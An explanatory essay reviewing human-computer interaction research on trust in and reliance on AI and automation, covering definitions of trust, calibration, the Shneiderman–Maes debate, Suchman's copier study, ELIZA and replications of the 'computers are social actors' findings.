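# Trust in AI: What Human-Computer Interaction Research Shows About Users, Workplaces and Oversight

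## What does it mean to trust a computer system?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use and understand computers. Trust became one of its subjects in the 1970s, when the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation, much as it governs how they deal with each other. Early work concerned autopilots, factory controllers and ship navigation, while much of the current work concerns AI systems that draft text, read medical scans or score loan applications. The practical problem is still that people act on incorrect machine output and disregard correct output.

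The word "trust" can be confusing because researchers have used it to mean a belief, an attitude, a plan or an action. An example helps distinguish these meanings. An analyst in a purchasing department has a forty-page contract from a supplier and a one-page summary written by an AI tool. Her director wants the summary by noon. She can forward it as it is, check it against the contract first, or write her own.

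When someone uses an AI tool to summarize a contract, her *trust* is her attitude that the tool will help her do the job, when she cannot be sure of the summary and could suffer if it is wrong. The tool's *trustworthiness* is how far it deserves that trust. *Reliance* is what she does, so if she forwards the summary, she has relied on the tool, whatever she feels about it. *Overreliance* is forwarding a summary that misstates the contract, and *underreliance* is discarding an accurate one and spending the morning writing her own. *Appropriate reliance* means using the good summaries and rejecting the bad. *Calibration* is how closely her trust matches the tool's capability. Her *mental model* is her understanding of what the tool does and when it fails, which may be wrong. For example, she might think it summarizes prose well but makes mistakes with tables.

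### An attitude and an act

This division follows Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*, a review by two engineers at the University of Iowa and one of the two works that researchers on AI most often cite for a definition of trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter, because the analyst would not need trust if she could see at a glance whether the summary was right, and she would have nothing to lose if nobody were ever going to act on it.

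Lee and See found that some earlier researchers defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to act, and a few as the vulnerable position a person is in after acting. To organise these definitions, they used a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the analyst believes that the last ten summaries were accurate, and she has heard a colleague complain about the tool. These beliefs shape her attitude, which is an evaluation and partly a feeling. The attitude leads her to intend to forward the summary, and she does so unless something prevents it, such as the director calling to ask for the whole contract.

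In this chain, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. The distinction matters because trust, as Lee and See put it, "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour. If researchers defined trust as the act of relying on a system, an analyst who forwarded the summary unread because the deadline was five minutes away would count as trusting it, and they could no longer separate the effect of trust from the effect of the deadline.

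The other much-cited definition places trust one step further along the chain. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about managers and colleagues, defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The paper treats actually taking the risk as a separate, later step. It also distinguishes trust from predictability, since a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't want to bring him any.

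The analyst may trust a tool by Lee and See's definition if she thinks well of it, even if she would never send its summaries without reading the contract. But her unwillingness to rely on the summaries means that she does not trust the tool by Mayer and colleagues' definition, at least not for this task. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the similar example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system but stays on her usual route. They think the two definitions are compatible because a person weighs her attitude towards a system (how good she thinks it is) against the perceived risk of the situation, and so forms an intention about whether to rely on it. Their model implies that someone can judge a machine accurately and still make the wrong choice about using it, because she has misjudged how well she would do without it.

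A pair of expected values makes the same point more exactly. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk on lessons from HCI research, presents a model in which a person compares

EU(rely) = pR − (1 − p)L

EU(not rely) = qR − (1 − q)L

where p is her estimate of the chance that the machine is right, q her estimate of the chance that she would be right herself, R the reward for a correct answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p − q)(R + L). She should therefore rely on the machine whenever she thinks it more likely to be right than she is. Trust enters only through p; half of the comparison is her opinion of herself. The algebra also has an odd consequence, which is that raising the stakes changes nothing, since R and L multiply both options alike. If people do behave differently when more is at stake, they must be counting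 something the two lines leave out, such as the effort of doing the work themselves or the extra blame for passing on a machine's mistake.

Experiments also show that people's stated trust can differ from their behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. A researcher's conclusion about whether people discount AI advice would therefore have depended on whether the study measured stated trust or behaviour. Another problem is that many questionnaires mix questions about trust ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") with questions about the system's perceived qualities ("Is ChatGPT reliable?") and add the answers together.

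### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into three kinds, which they call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, for example whether a tool's last thirty summaries matched their contracts. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the job, for example whether the tool reads the whole document or only the first ten pages. Purpose is why someone built the system and whether the present use falls within what they intended. If the makers designed the tool for news articles, an analyst who gives it contracts is using it for something else.

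These correspond roughly to the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues thought people look for in each other, namely ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence fits least well, because it means wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, and a summariser doesn't want anything. Lee and See acknowledge this difficulty, but argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions even though it has none of its own, so a user who knows what the designers were trying to do has some basis for trusting it.

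People also reason from one kind of information to another. After a run of good summaries, for example, they may infer that the method is sound and so expect more good summaries. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be sturdy, while trust based only on a track record can collapse at the first bad result. Lee and See stress that trust also depends on reputation, category and feeling, not just reasoning. People ordinarily respond more slowly to a warning system that gives false alarms. In an experiment Lee and See cite, gossip that the false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this slowing.

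Lee and See argue that trust guides people when fully understanding a system is impractical. If the analyst had a complete and correct mental model of the tool, she could predict each summary's faults and would have little need for trust, but no one has such a model of a complex system.

### Three ways to get it wrong

A person's trust can fail to match a system in its level, sensitivity or aim. Calibration concerns the level. An analyst who treats the tool as nearly flawless when it gets one contract in five wrong has too much trust, which Lee and See call overtrust. They call too little trust distrust, a slightly unfortunate label because in ordinary speech distrust can be deserved.

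Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If the company replaces a poor summariser with an excellent one and the analyst's opinion barely shifts, her trust has low resolution. Specificity is whether a user trusts the right parts of a system at the right times. The analyst shows functional specificity if she trusts the tool with prose but not with tables, and temporal specificity if she grows warier in the week after a software update. The psychologist Robert Hoffman has described trusting his word processor in both of these ways. He is sure that it will handle a simple document and that it will crash on a long one full of images, and after each upgrade he becomes tentative again about many of its functions.

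Calibrated trust, which gets most of the attention, doesn't by itself prevent overreliance. Suppose a tool gets eighteen of twenty summaries right and the analyst using it knows that rate. Her trust matches the tool's accuracy, but she still doesn't know which two summaries are wrong. If she forwards all twenty, she will overrely on the tool twice.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) imagine two models that sort loan applicants into good and bad risks, each with 50% accuracy. One guesses at random. The other does well on some groups of applicants and badly on others, and an explanation of its workings reveals which. A loan officer can sensibly trust the second model on the groups it handles well. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that people who talk of trusting a model to be correct need access to the patterns that separate its right answers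 from its wrong ones. A user with a good mental model of the system knows these patterns, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

### Misuse, disuse and the four outcomes

The terms for these errors predate current AI systems. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions, and *disuse* for neglecting or underusing it. They attributed much disuse to false alarms. They used a third term, *abuse*, for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the people who work alongside the machine and are left with whatever tasks it doesn't cover. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

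Lee and See give examples of each error. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost any benefit from them.

Misuse and disuse describe how someone treats a machine over time. Researchers who study AI advice usually look at one output at a time, and Liao lists the possibilities in a four-cell table.

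| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is good** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is bad** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (Liao's "appropriate non-reliance") |

The table is very useful because an experimenter can count the cases in each cell, and most numerical measures of reliance come from such counts. It suits a system that answers yes or no to a question with a known answer. Liao points out that it fits generated text badly. The analyst may keep two paragraphs of the summary, rewrite a third and take only an idea from the fourth, which makes it hard to say whether she has accepted the summary.

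"Good" is no easier to define. Liao gives the example of a job applicant who has a language model write a cover letter. The applicant wants the letter to be persuasive, the employer cares more about whether it is accurate and whether the applicant is open about how it was written, and rival applicants may think using the model is unfair. Whether the reliance was appropriate depends on whose standard one uses, and Liao doubts there is a single correct way to decide.

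### Trust for the right reason

Calibration measures how closely a person's trust matches a system's trustworthiness, but not why the person trusts it. Suppose an analyst trusts a tool because its pages look attractive and carry the company logo. If the tool happens to be good, it will only be luck that her trust looks well calibrated.

Jacovi and colleagues built their account around this possibility. They argue that people always trust a system to do something specific, such as give accurate output or keep a document private, and they call this a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can uphold it. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* if something else does. To test this, they imagine changing how well the system upholds the contract. If the user's trust would change as a result, it is warranted.

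Jacovi and colleagues use trust based on a polished interface as an example of unwarranted trust. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because a large budget pays for both, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right. But her trust would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Unwarranted trust doesn't always lead to disappointment, since the system may be sound anyway, but the user would have no warning if it stopped being sound.

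On this account, warranted trust can arise in two ways. A user may see how the system reaches its answers and find that the process matches her idea of good reasoning, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or she may judge the system by its results, like a patient who knows that her doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. The first way doesn't work for anyone who doesn't know what good reasoning in the field looks like, however simple and open the model is.

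The definition suggests measuring people's trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The size of the change in their trust indicates how much of it was warranted. This is a stricter test than asking people whether they trust a system, but users must have some chance to notice the change in the system. A person whose trust is based on past results will not revise it if she never learns how the new summaries turned out.

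Jacovi and colleagues draw a second lesson for experimenters. Because the definition of trust includes vulnerability, a question about trust doesn't measure it when participants have nothing at risk or already know the answer. They looked at seven collections of language tasks that researchers commonly use to study explanations of AI output. By their rough estimate, only two or three involved both real effort for the person and real harm from a mistake.

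### Can a machine be trusted at all?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a machine. They use "reliance" more broadly than HCI researchers do, to mean depending on something to behave as expected, so one can rely on a chair. Trust requires more. Annette Baier, whom Hatherley quotes in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), held in 1986 that it is reliance on another's good will, "as distinct from their dependable habits". The standard illustration is Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that the people of Königsberg could supposedly rely on it to plan their day. If he had stayed at home one afternoon, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them.

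Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that we can rely on AI, by calculating how it will perform, but cannot trust it. We can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But it cannot betray us or act out of good will or a sense of obligation, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan was objecting to a European Commission expert group's proposal to make AI itself, along with the people behind it, an object of trust. He also worries that talk of trustworthy machines draws responsibility away from those who build and use them. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and a cover for ethics washing.

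Some philosophers answer that the definition of trust is too narrow. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, notes that people naturally talk about trusting a map application or a phone battery, and he surveys several accounts that take such talk literally. For C. Thi Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it while no longer questioning whether it will work, as a climber can do with a rope. On this view, the analyst trusts the summariser once she has stopped checking it. Hatherley replies in *Data over dialogue* (2025) that the way people talk about trusting AI does not show that AI is a fitting object of trust.

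Ryan may well be right that machines cannot be trusted in the full moral sense, but HCI researchers can still study whether people treat them as something to trust. Everett and colleagues offer evidence that people do. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See define trust as an attitude of the user, which requires no good will in the machine. Ryan would call that attitude reliance, and an experimenter could accept the new label without changing any measurements. His objection matters more when something has gone wrong and people must decide whom to blame. Viehoff observes that dropping the word "trust" also has a drawback. If machines are not the sort of thing one can trust, one cannot distrust them either, and users lose a plain way of saying that a system has let them down before.

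People treat machine partners differently from human ones. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they would be handing it to an automatic controller, while others were led to believe that the same controller was another operator. Participants who thought their partner was human handed over control more readily if they believed that others saw them as untrustworthy. This belief made no difference for those who knew they were working with a machine, and their decisions followed their trust in their partner more closely than the other group's did. The experimenters suggested that people working with a machine may feel that the final responsibility is theirs alone, whereas people working with another person feel that they share it.

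## How have designers of computer systems pictured the people who use them?

Designers of computer systems have to guess what users will know, want and do, and the design depends on that guess. Engineers who automate a dairy or a power station expect an operator who will watch the process and step in when it goes wrong. Designers of command-line programs expect someone who already knows what she wants done and has learned the commands for it. Chatbot designers expect someone who will hold a conversation. Designers of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction, expect a supervisor who will hand over a job and check on it occasionally.

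Designers adopted these pictures roughly in that order, though they never dropped the older ones. HCI began with the person giving commands at a desk. According to *Reflecting Human Values in the Digital Age*, early researchers used methods from cognitive psychology to model one person's use of one desktop computer, and turned to groups of users in the 1990s, as networks spread. In *The Role of HCI in the Age of AI*, Harper distinguishes HCI from ergonomics by its goal. Ergonomists want the person and the machine together to work as efficiently as possible, whatever part the person plays, while HCI researchers want to preserve the user's discretion. Historically the difference was less clear, since early HCI researchers also cared a good deal about efficiency.

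### A photocopier with a plan

The classic study of the user as a partner in conversation comes from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Field staff had reported that customers found one of the company's copiers "too complicated". This puzzled its designers, because even the most complex copier is a fairly simple machine. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman spent about twenty hours watching new users in offices. They were plainly confused, and so was she, so she decided she needed video. She then filmed first-time users of an "expert help system" attached to a large copier, and described what she filmed in *Plans and Situated Actions*, published as a Xerox report in 1985 and as a book in 1987.

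The copier's system first asked about the original document and the copies the user wanted. It used the answers to select a plan, which it displayed as a series of instructions. The last instruction on each display called for an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. When the sensors registered a change, the program checked the procedure backwards from its final step until it found an unmet condition, then displayed the instruction for meeting it. The designers assumed that anyone who had stated a goal and was following the instructions must be carrying out the selected plan.

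This often worked. When one pair repeated a job with a smaller page size, the program skipped the steps they had already done, as a human helper would have. It had no record of those steps, but skipped them because the cover was still closed.

Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs, because two people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is going on. She arranged her transcripts in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what it could detect, what it did in response, and the designers' reason for that response. Most of what made the users' actions understandable was in the first column, and the machine detected only a few traces of their behaviour.

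One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, which meant first making a loose master copy. They made it, ran off the copies, found the pages in the wrong order and started again. They did not change their job description, so the display showed the instruction to open the attachment for bound documents. One of them raised and lowered the attachment, hoping the copier would register the step as done. Eventually they realised that they should answer "no" when asked if the original was bound. Their description still fit the job as a whole but not the current step, which was copying the loose master.

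Other users made mistakes, but the machine's responses suggested they were doing the right thing. Two people who wanted four copies of a multi-page document loaded only the first page, as earlier copiers required, and pressed Start. "So it made four of the first?" one asked, looking at the display, which reported that the copies were ready. A bystander who knew the copier would have spotted the misunderstanding from her question, but the sensors detected only that there was a document in the feeder, not whether it had one page or several. She put in page two. The display then showed an instruction to remove the original, which she thought meant page one, and that had already been removed. She waited for the copier to start, but the program would not continue until the feeder was empty.

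Users also misread the machine because they applied the habits of conversation to it. Several closed the whole bound-document attachment instead of the small cover inside it, which returned the copier to an earlier state and made it display an earlier instruction again. When a person repeats an instruction, the listener usually infers that she made a mistake. These users at first thought the repeated instruction was a new one, and therefore that they had done the last step correctly. One accepted this even though she had "just banged it down" instead of sliding anything to the left as instructed.

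Suchman grants that a programmer could fix some of these faults, for instance by having the copier check for more than one page, but points out that some versions of the problem are harder to test for than others. She argues more broadly that a plan works like a map, which is useful to a traveller who can also look at the ground. The users could look around and revise their idea of what an instruction meant, while the program had only the plan and a handful of sensors. Her recordings are better evidence of how such misunderstandings arise than of how common they are, since she chose tasks she knew gave newcomers trouble and did not set out to count errors.

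She also explains why an exchange with a machine can feel like a conversation when so little is getting through. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students found coherent advice in the answers. If two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper reason. (Later experimenters tested whether people extend other social habits, such as politeness, to computers.)

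### Configuring the user

The sociologist Steve Woolgar approached the same problem from the manufacturer's side by studying usability trials at a microcomputer company, in which staff watch someone try out a product and note where she gets stuck. Woolgar's chapter in *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991) argues that in these trials designers both learn what users are like and "configure the user", by defining who the user is and limiting what she can sensibly do with the machine. By this reasoning, loading one page at a time was an error only because Xerox's designers had decided that a competent user loads them all at once.

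Woolgar's account gives designers a lot of power. Mackay, Carne and colleagues, in *Reconfiguring the user*, studied a method of software development that involves users throughout. They replied that producers "encode" a technology but users also "decode" it, forming their own interpretations of what it is for. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams take Woolgar's paper as a prime example of why sociologists of technology should pay more attention to method, and they want linked series of studies instead of single snapshots. Their criticism seems fair, because a usability trial shows designers when they have most control, before customers have spent time using the product. However, there is little other evidence to compare with Woolgar's. Reeves, who has studied how usability findings emerge during tests, says that sociologists have otherwise paid usability laboratories little attention.

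### From two gulfs to three

In the 1980s, Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman gave designers terms for these troubles. *GUIDE* (2026), a paper on tools for designing AI-generated interfaces, summarises the *gulf of execution* as the gap between a user's goals and the actions available for reaching them, and the *gulf of evaluation* as the gap between the state of the system and what the user can understand of it. A user faces the gulf of execution when she can't find the copier's document cover, and the gulf of evaluation when she asks for five copies, gets one, and can't tell whether this is a fault or a normal halfway stage. Hutchins and his colleagues recommended *direct manipulation*, in which people act on visible objects, for example by dragging a file to a bin, so that they can see both what they can do and what they have done.

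A chatbot's empty text box doesn't list what the program can do, as a menu would, even though it appears to close the gulf of execution by letting the user type whatever she likes. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam et al., 2023) therefore adds a third gulf, the difficulty of forming an intention that will get the desired response from a language model, and divides it into three gaps. The analyst with the forty-page contract may not know that the tool could compare it with last year's (the capability gap) or how to describe the comparison she needs (the instruction gap). She also may not know what a good comparison would look like or how to judge the one she gets (the intentionality gap). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people tend to leave necessary detail out of their prompts and can't see how a prompt leads to a particular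 output.

Researchers disagree about which difficulty matters most. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) argues that prompt libraries, templates and sketch input have done much to help people express what they want, while the gulf of evaluation has received far less attention. In its cases of people building software with AI, some users worked out how to put a constraint into words during a single episode, but none learned to evaluate what came back. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) is more pessimistic. It divides the problem into specifying a task, controlling the process and validating the result, and suggests that no interface may fully bridge any of these gulfs once AI is advanced enough, whereas Norman thought good design could bridge the gulfs he described. If that is right, users will often have to rely on trust, in the way Lee and See described.

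### Control or delegation

At two conferences in early 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated whether people should operate computers or delegate to them. A magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems with rapid, incremental and reversible actions and immediate feedback. His best argument was that people can answer for what a computer does only if they can predict what their actions will produce, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages them to blame the machine. He also believed that designers of agents underestimated human eyesight. His laboratory had plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on their treatment. The chart showed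 many decisions past the 25-day limit, and some odd lines that looked like a software bug but turned out to be groups of people brought in on the same day in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for such a pattern.

Maes argued that people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. Twenty years earlier, everything on a computer was where its owner had put it, but the web changed constantly, its new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of was growing. She didn't think a better interface would remove the need to delegate, and said she wouldn't repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. Her software agents would learn a person's habits, take the initiative, and keep working while the person did something else. An agent could, for example, sell a second-hand CD by asking $12, accepting no less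 than $9, and keeping the price high until near the end of two months.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must understand them and be able to overrule them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table", so long as what the user saw stayed predictable. An accident with an autofocus camera, which Maes had given as an example of an agent, helped Shneiderman's case. A colleague used Shneiderman's camera to photograph the debate, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because the colleague didn't know that the subject had to be in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself, the photographer and the manufacturer.

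Maes's main prediction, that people would hand whole tasks to agents, has come true. She was also right that agents would rely more on machine learning than on hand-written rules of reasoning. Shneiderman was wrong about language, since people now direct agents largely in ordinary sentences. He had said that natural-language interaction had not been a success, and named several failed products for querying databases and running spreadsheets. Maes hadn't foreseen the move to natural language either, or at least hadn't relied on it, as most of her agents had no natural-language interface.

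Shneiderman's requirements have nevertheless held up well. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants could correct a single step of an agent's work, and all of them found this useful. But five were reluctant to make corrections because they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps, and participants complained that they couldn't undo a step or compare alternatives. The properties they found missing are more or less those on Shneiderman's 1982 list. Three participants also struggled to turn their goals into instructions, so they let the agent choose assumptions and standards for them.

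Maes limited her case to applications in which a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Her argument applies much better to the second-hand CD than to a company's accounts, and people now use agents for both.

Shneiderman returned to the debate in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He calls it dangerous to start from machine autonomy, citing stock-market flash crashes, deaths involving self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and he proposes activity logs modelled on flight recorders. Logs help investigators after a failure, but they don't let a user foresee one. Direct manipulation is also not enough when an agent takes hundreds of steps, because approving each one saves the user little effort. The user is then closer to an operator in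 a control room. Shneiderman made this comparison in 1997, warning that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped. Researchers who study people supervising AI agents have since taken up the problem.

### Software that infers motives

Maes's agents already drew conclusions from users' behaviour. One of them, Letizia, collected keywords from the web pages a person visited and checked the links ahead for similar material. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer motives as well as interests. They give the example of a student who has a chatbot do her homework. A system that learns only from what she does will offer to do more of her homework, even though she may want to master the subject but be short of time.

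Their software takes screenshots while a person works, and a language model turns these into plain observations. Another model groups observations that conflict or recur and proposes a motive to explain each group. The same observation can support several explanations. The model does this for each day, then repeats the process on the daily results to find motives that persist across days.

Nine people let the software record them for at least four days, then rated statements about themselves from −3 to +3. Some statements came from the new method and others from an earlier one that mostly reported facts and preferences. Participants thought the new statements revealed more about who they were (an average of 1.17, against −0.37) but rated them less accurate (1.30, against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the new method gained depth without sacrificing accuracy, because the difference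 in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That reading is generous, because with so few people the result is also compatible with a real loss of accuracy.

Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an agent might take for them, on a scale from 1 to 7. Actions based on inferred motives scored higher for meeting underlying needs than actions based on the task alone (4.60 against 3.84), and both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For one writer's project report, the task-based agent proposed an outline, while the motive-based agent linked her social media browsing to uncertainty about her work and proposed short work sessions with scheduled breaks. The agent had more trouble carrying out the proposals. It completed 72% of the actions it attempted, and participants rated the quality slightly below neutral on average.

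One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the software's conclusions about her. But Garfinkel's students also found good sense in answers that a counsellor gave at random. Participants rated only statements drawn from their own recordings, so the study can't show how many would have seemed just as true of somebody else.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to overinterpret. One participant found some of the conclusions "dramatized". Another had made her recordings during spring break, and the resulting description didn't match how she saw herself the rest of the year. A third read in the software's output that the time he spent cooking with friends was harming his research. He first wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much, then agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem. Screenshots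 reveal far more than a copier's sensors did, but they still leave out most of a person's life. An agent that acts on a motive the user never stated is also harder to predict than one that does as she asks, a concern Shneiderman raised in 1997. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting the model decline to interpret when it is uncertain, and letting users edit what it proposes.

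## Do people treat computers as if they were people?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program that could hold a typed conversation in English with almost no information about what the words meant (*ELIZA*, 1966). It scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

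The best-known version of ELIZA replied roughly as certain psychotherapists would. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has some purpose, much as Garfinkel's students found good sense in random answers. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that the program was not human. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted to study how people interpret what a machine prints, because he saw that they were beginning to base important decisions on it, and had not set out to build a chatbot.

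The most famous story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary, and the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) brings together his accounts of it. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. Yet after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he had concluded that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story doesn't support anything so strong. A person may want privacy for what she types without believing that anyone is there to read it, as she might with a diary. (The sample conversation that Weizenbaum published is not a perfect record either. The project found an earlier version in the archives in which the user hopes to get along with her father, where the published one has her mother.)

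The secretary's case also helps to distinguish polite or confiding behaviour from belief that a system has a mind and from trust in its answers. She behaved as if she were confiding in someone. By Weizenbaum's account, she did not think the program was a person, and nobody recorded whether she would have taken its advice.

### The social-actors theory

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and their colleagues developed the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA). It holds that people apply the rules of human social life to computers even though they know computers are not human. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) drew on 35 studies and described a method for designing more. A researcher takes a published result about how people treat each other, replaces "person" with "computer", and runs the experiment again.

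*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) lists several results from this programme. People preferred computers that flattered them and rated a computer more favourably when experimenters called it a teammate. They thought a machine with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about computers.

Reeves and Nass attributed these responses to evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so treating it as one was a safe default. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called the process mindless, meaning that people follow a familiar social routine and overlook the signs that it doesn't fit. Reeves and Nass distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a mistaken belief that an object is human. They considered that belief rare. They thought people could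 suppress a social response, but only with effort, and not easily when tired or distracted.

Reeves and Nass also predicted that if the response doesn't come from ignorance, experience should not remove it. They reported finding it in every group they had tested, including technology experts, and wrote that "all people" respond this way automatically and unconsciously.

### Rating a computer to its face

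The experiment most closely associated with the theory concerns politeness. Reeves and Nass introduce it with the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" People would probably tell him he was doing well, but might be franker with a pollster who called that evening. The experimenters wanted to know whether people would also give kinder answers to a computer that asked about itself.

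In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment using the original scripts. Each participant sat at a computer that displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, participants indicated how much they already knew about it. They believed the computer was using their answers to choose from 1,000 facts, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order.

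Participants then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. They wrongly believed that every question had a correct answer, and the computer told all of them that they had got the same eight right. While going through the results, it also displayed praise for its own performance, such as "this computer performed extremely well". This made clear what a polite reply would be. The designers otherwise kept human touches to a minimum, with no pictures or voices, and the computer never called itself "I".

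Finally, participants rated the sessions on a list of adjectives such as "helpful", "competent" and "friendly". Some answered on the computer they had learned from, and others on an identical computer elsewhere. The questions were the same, so any difference in the ratings should have come from which computer they answered on.

In the original study, published in 1994 with ten people per condition, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, as one would expect if people were giving a standard polite answer. When the experimenters explained their prediction afterwards, all the participants said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer, and that they had not been thinking of the programmer. Those who used two machines assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness to the programmer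 would not explain why they gave lower ratings on the second. *Are people polite to computers?* (1999) reports the same pattern with 30 people and computers that spoke. According to Reeves and Nass, people were no more polite to computers with voices than to those that used only text.

Heyselaar ran the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants from a Dutch university's volunteer pool. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants answered on the same computer or a different one, and the spread of the answers did not differ significantly either.

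### Why the difference disappeared

Heyselaar thinks the novelty wore off. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, and a machine that taught them, marked their answers and praised itself would have been new to them. She points to robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching shrank after three weeks, and to a study in which people rated a chatbot "friend" lower for intimacy and likability each time they talked to it.

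This explanation is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as novel. Heyselaar treats a robot as novel in a successful 2016 study and robots as familiar in an unsuccessful one from 2021. She counts text chatbots as already familiar in 2003. It would be easy to sort the studies this way after seeing their results. Gambino and colleagues also list a 2018 experiment with mobile phones among the theory's successes, and by then most American adults had owned a smartphone for years.

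The original study's small sample is at least as serious a concern. With ten people in each group, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant on the usual statistical test. A study that small can detect only very large effects, and is likely to overestimate any it finds. The 1994 difference was roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. Heyselaar's was −0.03, with a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation. If people are still polite to desktop computers, the effect must be far smaller than Nass and his colleagues reported.

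Her experiment can't show whether the effect faded over 30 years or was never that large, although the title of her paper implies that it faded. The original team obtained the result more than once, but the repetitions came from the same researchers and used similarly small groups. The published accounts also differ slightly. Heyselaar describes 30 students in three conditions, while Reeves and Nass describe a first experiment with 22 people in two.

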